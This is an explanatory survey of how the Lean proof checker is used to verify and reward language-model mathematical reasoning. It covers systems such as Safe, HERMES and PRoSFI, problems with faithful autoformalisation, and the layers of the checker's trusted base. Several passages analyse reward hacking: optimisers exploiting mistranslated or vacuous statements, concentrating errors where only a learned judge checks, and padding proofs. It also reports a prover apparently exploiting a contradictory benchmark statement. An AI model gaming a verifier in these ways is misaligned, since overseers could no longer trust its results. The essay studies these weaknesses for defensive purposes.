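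*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes how Lean elaborates each tactic in such a script, working out the details the script leaves implicit and computing what remains to be proved. Here `apply h` replaces the goal q with the goal p, because h turns a proof of p into a proof of q. Then `exact hp` supplies the proof of p, and no goals remain.

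Elaboration also builds a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument. For this theorem the term is

fun p q hp h => h hp

In Lean's logic a proposition is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of p → q is a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q, so `h hp` applies the function h to the proof hp. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the types fit. Here hp has type p, which h accepts, so the result has type q, as the theorem requires. If the script had ended with `exact h`, Lean would have reported an error, because h is a proof of p → q and the goal at that point was p.

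Other tactics do much more, such as `linarith`, which searches for proofs of linear equations and inequalities. These tactics are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and a language model may have written the script that calls them. The kernel checks the finished term without relying on whatever produced it, so neither matters much to the guarantee. Unless the kernel itself is faulty, an optimiser cannot prove a false theorem, however many scripts it submits.

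Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and produces a warning. Translation programs use it to test whether a statement is well formed before anyone tries to prove it.

### A failed proof is not a refutation

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The hypotheses are part of that statement, so the theorem above establishes only that q holds if p and p → q do.

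Rejection carries much less information than acceptance. It shows only that this script failed, and another might succeed. To show that a claim is false, someone has to prove its negation. Consider the claim that, for every x, if x² = 9, then x = 3. Lean cannot prove it, because x could be −3. Lean also cannot prove that, for every x, if x² = 9, then x ≠ 3, because x could be 3. Lean can prove the correct negation, which is that x² = 9 and x ≠ 3 for at least one x. A program that looks for refutations therefore has to negate the whole claim, including the words "for every x".

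When retrograde analysis finishes, every chess position it hasn't labeled a win or a loss is a draw. A proof search has no comparable stopping point, so a statement it hasn't proved or refuted remains open.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) shows the effect of ignoring this difference in logic puzzles made up of facts, rules and yes/no questions. A simple program labels the answers by forward chaining, repeatedly applying the rules to the known facts until nothing new appears. Bao, Fu and Witbrock translated 187 of the questions into Lean and compared its verdicts with the labels. Lean's verdicts matched 99.0% of the 105 "true" labels but only 71.7% of all the labels. By subtraction, they matched about 30 of the 82 "false" labels, or 36.6%.

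The disagreement probably arises because the puzzles label as false any statement that cannot be derived. Suppose a puzzle states that Anna is kind, that kind people are honest and that honest people are trusted. Forward chaining derives that Anna is trusted. If the puzzle's designer deletes the rule about kind people, forward chaining can no longer derive this, so the label changes to "false". Lean can then prove neither that Anna is trusted nor that she isn't, because the remaining premises are consistent with both. Some puzzles also contain contradictory premises, from which Lean can prove anything, which may explain part of the disagreement.

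The difference matters a great deal if the verdict is used as a reward. In the training method of Bao and colleagues, a model gains a point when its answer matches the forward-chaining program's and loses one when it doesn't. If Lean replaced that program and every undecided question counted as a mismatch, the figures above suggest that the model could lose a point on nearly two thirds of the questions whose expected answer is "false". Counting every failed proof as "false" would fit the puzzles better, but a true statement would then count as false whenever the proof search was too weak to prove it.

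### One algebra step, from text to verdict

Language models usually reason in ordinary language, so a program has to translate a step before Lean can check it. This translation is called autoformalisation. The complete procedure has four stages:

1. A language model translates the step into a formal statement, with the facts it depends on as hypotheses.
2. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
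3. A prover, usually another language model, writes proof scripts until Lean accepts one or the budget runs out. It may also try to prove the negation.
4. The program returns a verdict of proved, refuted or undecided.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give an example about a shirt. The sale price is $14.40, which is 60% off the original price, and the question asks for the original price. A language model's solution ends with the step "So, the original price of the shirt was $36." The translation and the proof are as follows:

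```
theorem test
  (sale_price original_price : ℝ)
  (h₀ : sale_price = 14.40)
  (h₁ : sale_price = 0.4 * original_price) :
  original_price = 36 := by
  rw [h₀] at h₁
  ring_nf at h₁
  linarith
```

The two prices are real numbers. Hypothesis h₀ comes from the question, and h₁ expresses "60% off" as 40% of the original price. The tactic `rw` replaces the sale price in h₁ with 14.40, and `ring_nf` rewrites the result with fractions, so that 72/5 equals 2/5 of the original price. Then `linarith` proves that the original price is 36 by ruling out higher and lower prices. If the price were above 36, two fifths of it would be more than 72/5, which contradicts h₁. A price below 36 would make it less than 72/5, which also contradicts h₁. Lean builds a term from these arguments, the kernel accepts it, and the verdict is "proved".

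Suppose the solution had ended with $24 instead. No script can prove that answer from the same hypotheses, so a system that tries only the original statement returns the same verdict as it would for a correct step that was too hard for its prover. A system that also tries the negation returns "refuted", because the prover can show that the price is $36 and therefore not $24.

A proof of the last step doesn't show that the earlier steps are correct. If an earlier step got the discount wrong, and the translator copied that step into the hypothesis, h₁ would be `sale_price = 0.6 * original_price`. Lean would then prove that the original price was $24. The inference is correct, and the mistake is in the earlier step, where another check might catch it. If the translator introduced the error, other checks might not catch it.

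One way to use the proof checker's verdicts in choosing a solution is to convert them into a formal score for each solution and multiply it by the score from a learned scorer. Suppose solution A has a learned score of 0.9 and a formal score of 0.3, while solution B has 0.6 and 0.7. The products are 0.27 and 0.42, so the system picks B, although A has the higher learned score. If the formal scores were closer together, at 0.5 and 0.6, the products would be 0.45 and 0.36, and the system would pick A.

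### Safe mixes the verdicts with a learned score

Liu and colleagues' system, Safe, combines scores in roughly this way to choose among five solutions to the same problem. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean statement, with up to three tries. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove each statement.

Every step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, its translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the translation worked but the prover found no proof. Safe never tries to prove a step's negation, so the last state includes both false steps and true steps that the prover could not prove.

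A small neural network reads the sequence of states and returns a number between 0 and 1. It learned from about 2,000 solutions which sequences tend to go with correct final answers. Safe then combines this number with a process reward model's score by weighted multiplication. So the system passes the kernel's exact verdicts through one learned scorer, then combines the result with the score from another.

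Liu and colleagues had good reason not to reject every solution with an unproved step. In a sample of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (71%) became valid Lean statements. The prover proved 25,017 of them, which is 81% of the statements but only 57% of all the steps. The other 43% of steps include some that needed no check, some that were not successfully translated, and some that the prover did not prove.

The states were also weak evidence about the final answer. Of the proved steps, 56.7% belonged to solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. These figures correspond to odds of 1.31 to 1 and 0.68 to 1, which differ by a factor of only about 1.9. The evidence is weak partly because a correct step can come before or after a mistake, and partly because many proofs fail more because of the translator or the prover than because of the step.

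The next table shows how often each method of choosing among five solutions picked a correct one on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The third column gives the result for the best of the four learned scorers tested for each model, and the fourth gives the result for the best combination of two.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Formal score alone | Best learned scorer | Best pair of learned scorers | Safe |
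|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 58.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 34.7% | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.2% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

Safe scored highest with every model, but it led the best pair of learned scorers by only 0.4 points (two problems in 500) to 2.3 points. For Llama 3.1, combining two learned scorers produced most of Safe's gain over a single one, so much of that gain may come from adding a second scorer of any kind. The formal score alone did worse than the best learned scorer in all four cases.

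These gains are small, and Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model.

### HERMES returns the verdict while the model is still reasoning

Safe checks a solution only after it is finished. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model call the checker while it is still reasoning and change its approach if a step fails.

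To check a step, the model describes the step and its context in English. A translator with 8 billion parameters makes up to four attempts to turn this description into a Lean statement. Once Lean accepts a statement as well formed, a language model translates it back into English and compares the result with the original description. If the two match, a prover tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel, with up to four attempts.

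The model receives one of three replies: correct, incorrect or not verified. It is instructed to rely on steps marked correct, within the given formalisation, to revise those marked incorrect, and to treat unverified ones with caution. HERMES also stores every proved step and adds the three most relevant ones to the hypotheses of later statements. Later proofs can therefore build on earlier ones without depending on a step that has never passed a check.

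In its basic form, HERMES gives the checker's reply to the model as advice, and the model may carry on after a refutation. There is no learned scorer for the verdict to mix with, filter or override. The model also chooses which steps to check, so a wrong step that it never submits gets no verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the checker 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME 2025, a harder school competition.

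The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 under several methods. CollegeMath and HARDMath2 contain university-level problems. Skywork is a learned reward model that scores whole answers.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no checking | 95.8% | 50.0% | 79.8% | 25.6% |
| Best of five, chosen by Skywork | 97.4% | 53.3% | 80.4% | 30.8% |
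| Best of five, Safe with a newer translator and prover | 96.6% | 60.0% | 80.1% | 30.3% |
| One solution with HERMES | 98.4% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 33.6% |
| Five solutions with HERMES, chosen by Skywork | 98.2% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 36.5% |

One solution with HERMES beat the best of five without it on every benchmark. The gain is largest on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50% to 70% is six more correct answers. In the last row, a learned scorer again makes the final choice, and it could still give high scores to mistakes that the checks missed.

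The comparison with Safe suggests that how a system uses its verdicts matters more than the strength of its prover. Ospanov and colleagues gave Safe the newer translator and prover that HERMES uses, which raised Safe's accuracy by only about half a point on average across three models and four benchmarks. Safe can only choose among existing solutions, while HERMES lets the model try to repair a mistake.

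More samples can sometimes make up for this. On one test with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, choosing among 20 or more solutions gave higher accuracy than a single solution with HERMES, but used roughly 28 times as many tokens.

HERMES depends heavily on getting a verdict from Lean. When Ospanov and colleagues removed the prover model and relied on Lean's built-in solvers, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on AIME fell from 66.7% to 50.0%. Giving the translator four attempts instead of one raised accuracy on HARDMath2 from 16.6% to 30.3%, with four proof attempts per statement in both cases.

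HERMES found proofs for 87% of the steps it formalised on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. Geometry was overrepresented among the undecided steps. When Ospanov and colleagues sorted 50 of these from each benchmark by topic, geometry accounted for 16 from MATH-500 and 14 from AIME. Among 50 correctly formalised steps from each benchmark, only 1 from MATH-500 and 6 from AIME were about geometry. The researchers link this to Mathlib, which has over 56,000 declarations in algebra but only about 5,800 in geometry. An optimiser that favours solutions with unproved steps would therefore have more room for undetected errors in geometric arguments than in algebraic ones.

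### PRoSFI pays the full reward only when every step passes

A proof checker's verdicts can also be used to train a model. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. They first tried to make it write complete Lean proofs alongside its reasoning, but few of the proofs compiled. Those that did were often a single call to an all-purpose tactic and had little connection with the model's explanation.

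In a method called PRoSFI, the model follows its explanation with a list of its steps in a fixed format. Each entry gives the new conclusion as a logical formula, the premises and earlier steps it depends on, and the rule of inference. The model doesn't have to write any proofs.

In one puzzle, Hattie has moral courage (h₃), everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles (h₄), and Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for hers (h₁). In its first entry, the model lists h₃ and h₄ as premises and concludes that Hattie stands up for her principles. In its second, it uses this conclusion and h₁ to show that she gains respect. A program turns each entry into a separate small problem and passes it to Lean or another automatic solver. An entry may depend on at most four earlier statements, which keeps these problems easy.

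A solution earns 1.0 if its answer is right and the solver verifies every step. It earns 0.3 if the answer is right but at least one step fails, and 0.1 if the format is right but the answer is wrong. Anything else earns nothing. Training compares eight solutions to the same puzzle and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two earn 1.0 and six earn 0.3, the average is 0.475, so training makes the six less likely even though their answers are correct. If all eight earn 0.3, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Such ties probably explain much of the trouble with complete Lean proofs, since even after training only 14% of the solutions to hard puzzles earned the full reward.

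The results compare three kinds of training. A solution counts as sound if its answer is correct and a separate language model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds no invalid step in the reasoning. The "extra" puzzles are harder than any in the training data.

| Reward based on | Correct, hard puzzles | Sound, hard puzzles | Correct, extra puzzles | Sound, extra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
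| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI's structured steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Training on final answers alone produced a model that usually reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. PRoSFI more than tripled the share of sound solutions without reducing accuracy. It had a similar effect on a second kind of puzzle, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With eight characters, the share of sound solutions rose from 48% to 81%.

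PRoSFI has no learned reward model, so the solver's result doesn't have to be weighed against a learned score. A solution loses 0.7 points for a step that the solver can't verify, whether the step is false or merely too hard to check. Some correct solutions lose reward this way, but no solution with an unproved step gets the full reward. Over time, the model should learn to write steps that the solver can verify.

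These puzzles suit the method unusually well because each comes with a formal version of every premise, so the dataset's creators have already done the hardest part of autoformalisation. Chen and colleagues report results for whole solutions, but not the share of individual steps that the solver decided.

The solver also checks only the list of steps, which is one reason a verified solution isn't always sound. The explanation above the list can contain an invalid inference that the list leaves out, and the solution will still earn the full reward.

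Checking steps can also help after training. Chen and colleagues sampled several solutions to a puzzle and chose one in which every step passed the checker. If no solution passed, they took a majority vote. The share of sound solutions rose with the number of samples.

### Rewards for single tactics

Translation is unnecessary if the model writes in Lean from the start. Kim and Yun trained 7-billion-parameter provers of this kind on theorems already stated formally. The reward for such a model is usually 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if it doesn't, so a proof that fails at the last of twenty tactics gets the same reward as one that fails at the first.

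Lean's error messages contain more information than this, because they show which tactic failed. Kim and Yun gave every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1. In a rejected proof, they gave −0.05 to each tactic before the first error, and −0.1 to the tactic with the error and each one after it. The later tactics may contain no errors, but the model wrote them to continue an argument that had already failed.

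To get the training signal for a tactic, the method subtracts the model's success rate on the theorem from the tactic's score. It adds this to the usual signal for the whole proof, which is the proof's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The success rate is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, which gives the following values:

| Tactic | Whole-proof signal | Tactic signal | Sum |
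|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a rejected proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

The sum applies only to the first token of each tactic, which usually contains its name. The remaining tokens receive the whole-proof signal.

The method gives a valid tactic in a failed proof almost the same score as an invalid one. This is defensible because a valid tactic can be useless, for instance if it proves that 1 = 1. If valid tactics always earned a positive reward, the model could increase its reward by adding pointless lines to proofs that it never finishes. The method instead gives every tactic in a rejected proof a negative score, and Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable during training.

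The method raised one prover's success rate on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per theorem. Rewarding only whole proofs gave about half of that gain. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the rate rose from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but fell from 19.1% to 19.0% with 64. A second prover improved on both benchmarks, by less than a percentage point with 64 attempts.

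In this training, Lean's checks fully replace a learned scorer. Lean checks every tactic the model writes, except in proofs that exceed the 15-second time limit. The kernel checks the completed term of an accepted proof, but a rejected proof has no completed term, so the scores for its valid tactics depend on Lean's elaborator, which is larger and more complicated than the kernel.

A proof checker's time limit can also cause an undecided case to be counted as a failure. Kim and Yun tried four time limits, and 5 seconds gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often timed out and too few earned a reward. A limit of 30 seconds sometimes did worse than 10 or 15, perhaps because the shorter limits favour concise proofs.

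### What looser checking gains and gives up

More than a third of the steps in Safe's sample were left without a Lean proof, and HERMES often failed on geometry. Many useful arguments outside mathematics have no formal version. These limits are a reason to build a checker that keeps some of the rigor of a formal proof without using a formal language.

Such a checker could require the same list of premises and conclusions for every step as PRoSFI, but let the model write them in precise English. A language model would then judge each step separately from only the premises listed for it, so it could not fill a gap with something from elsewhere in the solution. This approach needs neither a translator nor a library of formalised geometry, and it returns a verdict on every step.

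The judge in the PRoSFI experiments gives some idea of how well a language model can do this. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten solutions from the model trained on final answers and ten from the model trained with PRoSFI. They agreed with nearly all the verdicts, and found the judge slightly too strict on the second group. But twenty solutions are far too few to measure a low error rate, and PRoSFI never trained the model against this judge, so the model had no opportunity to learn what the judge misses.

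Looser checking is no longer exact. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a flawed solution 2% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If an optimiser submits 100 flawed solutions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Asking the judge several times about each solution lowers this chance only if its mistakes vary between readings, because a solution that exploits a consistent blind spot will pass every time. The kernel's verdict on a given statement doesn't become less reliable with more attempts.

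Developers can use Lean for the steps it can check and a judge for the rest. But the optimiser will then select for errors in the steps that only the judge checks. Suppose that each flawed solution contains one wrong step, that Lean would catch it in 60% of cases, and that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the others. Only 2% of the flawed solutions pass, but all of them have their error outside Lean's coverage. A model trained on this reward can earn more by moving its weak arguments there. PRoSFI removes that incentive by withholding the full reward from any unproved step, but this works only on problems where nearly every correct step can be formally proved in practice.

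## Whether the formal statement means what the informal one did

A chess engine can look up a position in a tablebase directly because the position already has an exact description. A mathematical claim in English must first be translated into a formal statement, and a proof checker's verdict applies only to that statement. Faithfulness is agreement between the formal statement and the informal claim it stands for. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something that doesn't follow from its axioms. Even a sound checker can certify a statement that differs from the intended claim, and premise 3 then fails because the oracle's verdict is about a different claim.

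The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest uses comparator, which builds a suspect proof in isolation, has the kernel check it again and confirms that it proves the same statement as a trusted copy. Even this check would not catch a mistake that a person made in the trusted copy.

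### How a valid proof can certify the wrong claim

Some translation errors change a quantifier or the kind of number a variable stands for. For example, the claim that x² ≥ x for every real number x is false, because the square of ½ is ¼. If the translator declares x to be a natural number, the statement becomes true and can be proved in Lean, so the false claim passes.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example with a quantifier. The answer to a problem was 129, and the translator produced a statement of the form

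∃ n, n > 125 ∧ n = 129

This means that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true, but the formal statement leaves out the condition that made 129 the answer. Lean would also accept 130 or 5,000 in place of 129.

A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five sets of Lean problems and lists a vacuous one about a sequence a₁, a₂, and so on. The informal hypothesis is that, for every positive integer n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version drops the word "positive", so its hypothesis also covers n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, and a prover can complete the proof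 without any number theory.

Other errors come from conventions of the formal library. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x/0 to 0. This doesn't make the logic inconsistent, because theorems that need a nonzero divisor list that condition as a hypothesis. But in ordinary usage, the equation (x² − x)/x = 0 has only one solution, x = 1. If a language model claims that x = 0 is also a solution, Lean can prove it, since 0/0 is 0 in Mathlib.

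Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar convention, under which 2 − 3 is 0. One problem in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. In ordinary arithmetic, the second set contains all of the first and also the number 1. With Lean's subtraction, b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5, so the second set no longer includes 1 or 2. The true relation therefore can't be proved in Lean, although it is possible to prove that the first set contains the second.

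An unfaithful statement can be harder or easier to prove than the original. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. Statements that are too hard waste effort and hide correct answers. An optimiser exploits those that are too easy, because attempts to prove them succeed more often and earn more reward.

Some AI systems appear to have proved formal statements that differed from the intended problems. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute and Zhu (2025) describe a wrongly formalised MiniF2F problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had apparently solved it by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses. Zhu suspected that the model had learned to recognise such errors during reinforcement learning, but nobody in the exchange tested this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention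 another case, in which the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

### How often specialists find errors

Several groups have compared formal statements with their originals by hand. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, had experts label all 859 human-written formal statements in MiniF2F and ProofNet. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes three rounds of corrections to ProofNet, and *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a review of MiniF2F. Two other groups checked machine translations. Ospanov and colleagues had people check a sample of the reasoning steps that HERMES had translated. Bourigault and colleagues audited 45 examples from a system that used Lean to judge answers to MATH-500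 problems, to estimate how many of its proved statements were faithful.

| Statements | Translated by | Share with an error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | people | 16.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| MiniF2F | people | about 40% | *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* |
| ProofNet | people | 38.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| ProofNet | people | 31.8% (118 of 371) | *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* |
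| HERMES steps, MATH-500 | 8-billion-parameter translator | 14% | Ospanov and colleagues |
| HERMES steps, AIME 2025 | 8-billion-parameter translator | 20% | Ospanov and colleagues |
| Proved answers, MATH-500 | 7-billion-parameter coding model | about 57% | Bourigault and colleagues |

The two figures for MiniF2F differ widely. Several versions of the benchmark are in use, and reviewers probably disagree about when a simplified problem counts as a wrong one.

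The last row comes from a small sample with a single annotator, but it shows that a proof can mislead. An automatic check had rated 74% of the proved statements as correct and non-trivial. Many of these were true side facts like the one about 129, and only about 43% of all the proved statements were faithful. In 8% of the problems, Lean proved a statement for a wrong answer. If the kernel made no mistake, the translation must have been wrong each time.

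Experts overlook errors partly because the meaning of a statement can depend on a definition many pages earlier. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, describe one such error in ProofNet's version of a theorem from a linear algebra textbook. The textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, but ProofNet's version covers only the complex numbers. A reader who sees the theorem without the earlier definition cannot tell that the real case is missing.

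### The ProofGate audit

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audits proofs that the developers of three theorem provers released. It inspects the axioms behind each proof, searches for forbidden tactics and counterexamples, and scores how well each formal statement matches the informal problem.

The axiom check covered 635 proofs of MiniF2F problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. All of them passed under a standard that lets proofs rely on Lean's compiler, and none contained `sorry` or relied on any other extra axiom. Under a stricter standard that rules out relying on the compiler, all the DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 of the Kimina proofs failed because they use `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Those 11 proofs depend on more software than Lean's kernel, though this doesn't make their theorems false.

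The third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, left nothing to audit. Its files of "released proofs" for MiniF2F contained only the benchmark's problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

The statements did much worse than the proofs. On DeepSeek's share of the MiniF2F test set, 15.2% of the statements scored as misaligned with the informal problems. The alignment score comes from SBERT, a neural network that maps texts with similar content to similar lists of numbers. The audit therefore checked the proofs exactly but relied on a learned scorer to judge whether the statements matched the informal problems.

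Yang and colleagues point out that the share of statements the score flagged, 15.2%, is close to the 16.4% error rate that experts found for MiniF2F in *ReForm*. That is weak support for the score, because two methods can flag the same number of statements without flagging the same ones. If 15.2% of statements were flagged at random and 16.4% were wrong, only about 2.5% would be both flagged and wrong. A similarity score is also likely to miss errors that change a single symbol, such as writing ℕ for ℝ. The experts' labels are better evidence that the problem exists, and the score is a rough estimate of how common it is in this set of proofs.

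### Checking a translation

HERMES compares a back-translation of each formal step with the original before it tries to prove the step. This can catch a missing condition or a changed number, but not a difference that is lost when the Lean is translated back into words. The Lean expression `a / b = 0` becomes "a divided by b equals zero", which may match the original word for word even though Lean's division differs from ordinary division when b is zero. The HERMES steps in the table had been through this comparison, and 14% and 20% of them were still unfaithful.

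A translator can also correct a step without being asked. Suppose a solution to the shirt problem wrongly gives the original price as $24, but the translator solves the problem itself and writes 36 in the formal statement. Lean then proves the corrected statement, and the wrong step passes. Feng and colleagues cite a recent benchmark, FaithformBench, that tests whether translators make such corrections.

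Another method is to translate the claim twice and use Lean to prove that the two statements are equivalent. The result is exact, but it only covers whether the translations agree with each other. If both wrongly declare x to be a natural number, they still pass. When one of the translations is a reference written by a person, that reference has to be right. The test can also be too easy to pass, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. For example, Lean can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 if and only if there are infinitely many primes, by proving each side separately. Developers therefore have to limit the prover to simple rearrangements, which may be too weak to connect two good translations that use different definitions.

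Counterexample searches look for values that make a statement false, and related programs look for contradictions among its hypotheses. Each finding comes with a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checks on about 10,000 statements, counting copies and versions of the same benchmark separately, and obtained 398 certified findings. Of these, 199 concerned axioms in a single benchmark, and 79 were counterexamples. But these searches can't detect a statement that is true but different from the intended one, which is the kind of error that can cause a wrong answer to be accepted. Their results are also harder to interpret when the claim comes from a language model. If a formalised textbook theorem has a counterexample, the translation is almost certainly wrong, but a model's reasoning step may itself be false.

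For the remaining errors, developers mostly rely on language models as judges. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a model approves each statement or sends it back for redrafting before any proof search begins. The best judge in *ReForm* was right about 85.8% of the statements. Feng and colleagues tested newer models by having them match the parts of each formal statement with their informal counterparts and label each match as faithful or not. The overall verdicts implied by GPT-6 Astra's labels were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But Astra found every defect in only 34.3% of the flawed items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. A system that uses such a judge to decide what to fix may repair one error and leave another in place.

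The judges also tend to give a definite verdict when a claim is ambiguous. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding definitions from 85 items so that the remaining text allowed two readings, and the translation was faithful under only one of them. Astra recognised the ambiguity in only 28.2% of cases. When the researchers supplied the definitions for each reading, it judged both correctly 96.9% of the time.

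A judge's error rate on one kind of statement is a poor guide to its error rate on another. One of the judges in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) had a false-negative rate of 9.8% on MiniF2F and 73.3% on ProofNet. Even with all the paper's judges combined, 9.0% of the ProofNet translations were wrong but passed.

All of these judges are learned scorers, and the translation process optimises against them. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of unfaithful translations and its errors are independent, a step that the translator always gets wrong has a 34% chance of passing within the four attempts that HERMES allows. Training can also exploit a judge's errors. In *ReForm*, the translator gets its main reward when Lean accepts a statement as well formed and a 14-billion-parameter judge rates it consistent with the problem, so the translator can learn to produce unfaithful statements that this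 judge passes.

Human review avoids that pressure, but people make mistakes too, as the error rates for MiniF2F and ProofNet show. *Fyan* (2026) compared its own judge with a simpler one on 300 of the statements that the experts for *ReForm* had labelled. According to the original labels, only the simpler judge was right on 45 statements, and only Fyan's was right on 22. After a re-check of the labels, the numbers were 24 and 43, so at least 21 of these 67 labels must have changed. The re-check favoured Fyan's own judge, so it calls for some caution, but the first or the second set of labels must contain many mistakes.

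Reviewers can catch more errors by combining methods. When ProofNet was corrected, reviewers read every statement, then ran a prover and checked whether its proofs relied on errors they had missed. A surprisingly short proof of a hard theorem is a sign that the formal statement may be wrong.

### One statement for a whole proof, or one for every step

Defenders of proof checkers rightly point out that a statement is much shorter than its proof. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, whatever its length or author, and check only the statement. OpenAI has published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs, and according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation means reading twelve statements. In *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), the main theorem depends on four short definitions.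 Specialists can check that much carefully and independently of one another.

The reader also has to check everything the formal statement depends on. The Morgan–Mullen proof takes two results from the literature as axioms, so their formal statements need the same scrutiny as the theorem. A theorem can also assume the hard part of its own conclusion. *A fully Lean-verified quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity* (2026) warns that a theorem of the form "if the desired bound holds, then the conclusion holds" can pass an axiom check and prove very little. Software can help find such assumptions. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, lists the hypotheses that each proof actually uses.

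Large projects are harder to review because the reader first has to find the right statements. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, note that a collection of Lean files can compile even though its central theorem is weaker than the one in the paper it formalizes. Their program matches each result in a paper with its formal counterpart and checks mechanically whether the proof is complete. A language model decides whether the two statements correspond. With two different models, the program classified about 92% of 98 results correctly.

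The reply fails when every step of an argument needs its own statement, as in HERMES, where nobody reads the statements before the verdict goes back to the model. If errors were independent, HERMES's error rates in the table and the number of checks DeepSeek-V3.2 made per problem would imply that the chance of every translation for a problem being faithful was about 44% on MATH-500 (0.86^5.5) and 10% on AIME (0.80^10.4). The true figures should be higher, because errors probably cluster in the harder problems.

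Training would require far more formal statements than one person could review. With 10,000 problems, eight solutions to each and ten steps per solution, a single pass produces 800,000 statements. Someone who reviewed 100 a day would need 8,000 working days, and the next pass would produce new statements to review.

A model that writes its whole proof in Lean, like the ones Kim and Yun trained, avoids this problem. People can review the theorem's statement once, before training, and it stays the same however many proofs the model attempts. A system that translates informal steps into Lean produces new statements with each attempt, so an optimiser that samples more solutions also gets more chances to find a mistranslation that Lean will prove.

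## Faults in proof checkers and in the pipelines around them

Even when people have reviewed the statement to be proved, a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. The trusted base is all the software and axioms that must be correct for a checker's verdict to be correct. Premise 4, that the oracle is free of faults, applies to the whole trusted base, of which the kernel is only a small part.

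A system that trains or tests a prover with Lean typically relies on five layers:

1. The kernel checks the finished proof term. It depends on Lean's runtime, which manages its memory, and on a separate library for arithmetic with very large numbers.
2. The axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and users can add more. The placeholder `sorry` also works through an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows.
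3. The compiler matters if a proof uses native evaluation (running compiled code), as 11 proofs in the *ProofGate* audit did.
4. A server program passes each submission to Lean and reports whether it compiled.
5. A text filter looks for `sorry`, since Lean still compiles a file that contains it.

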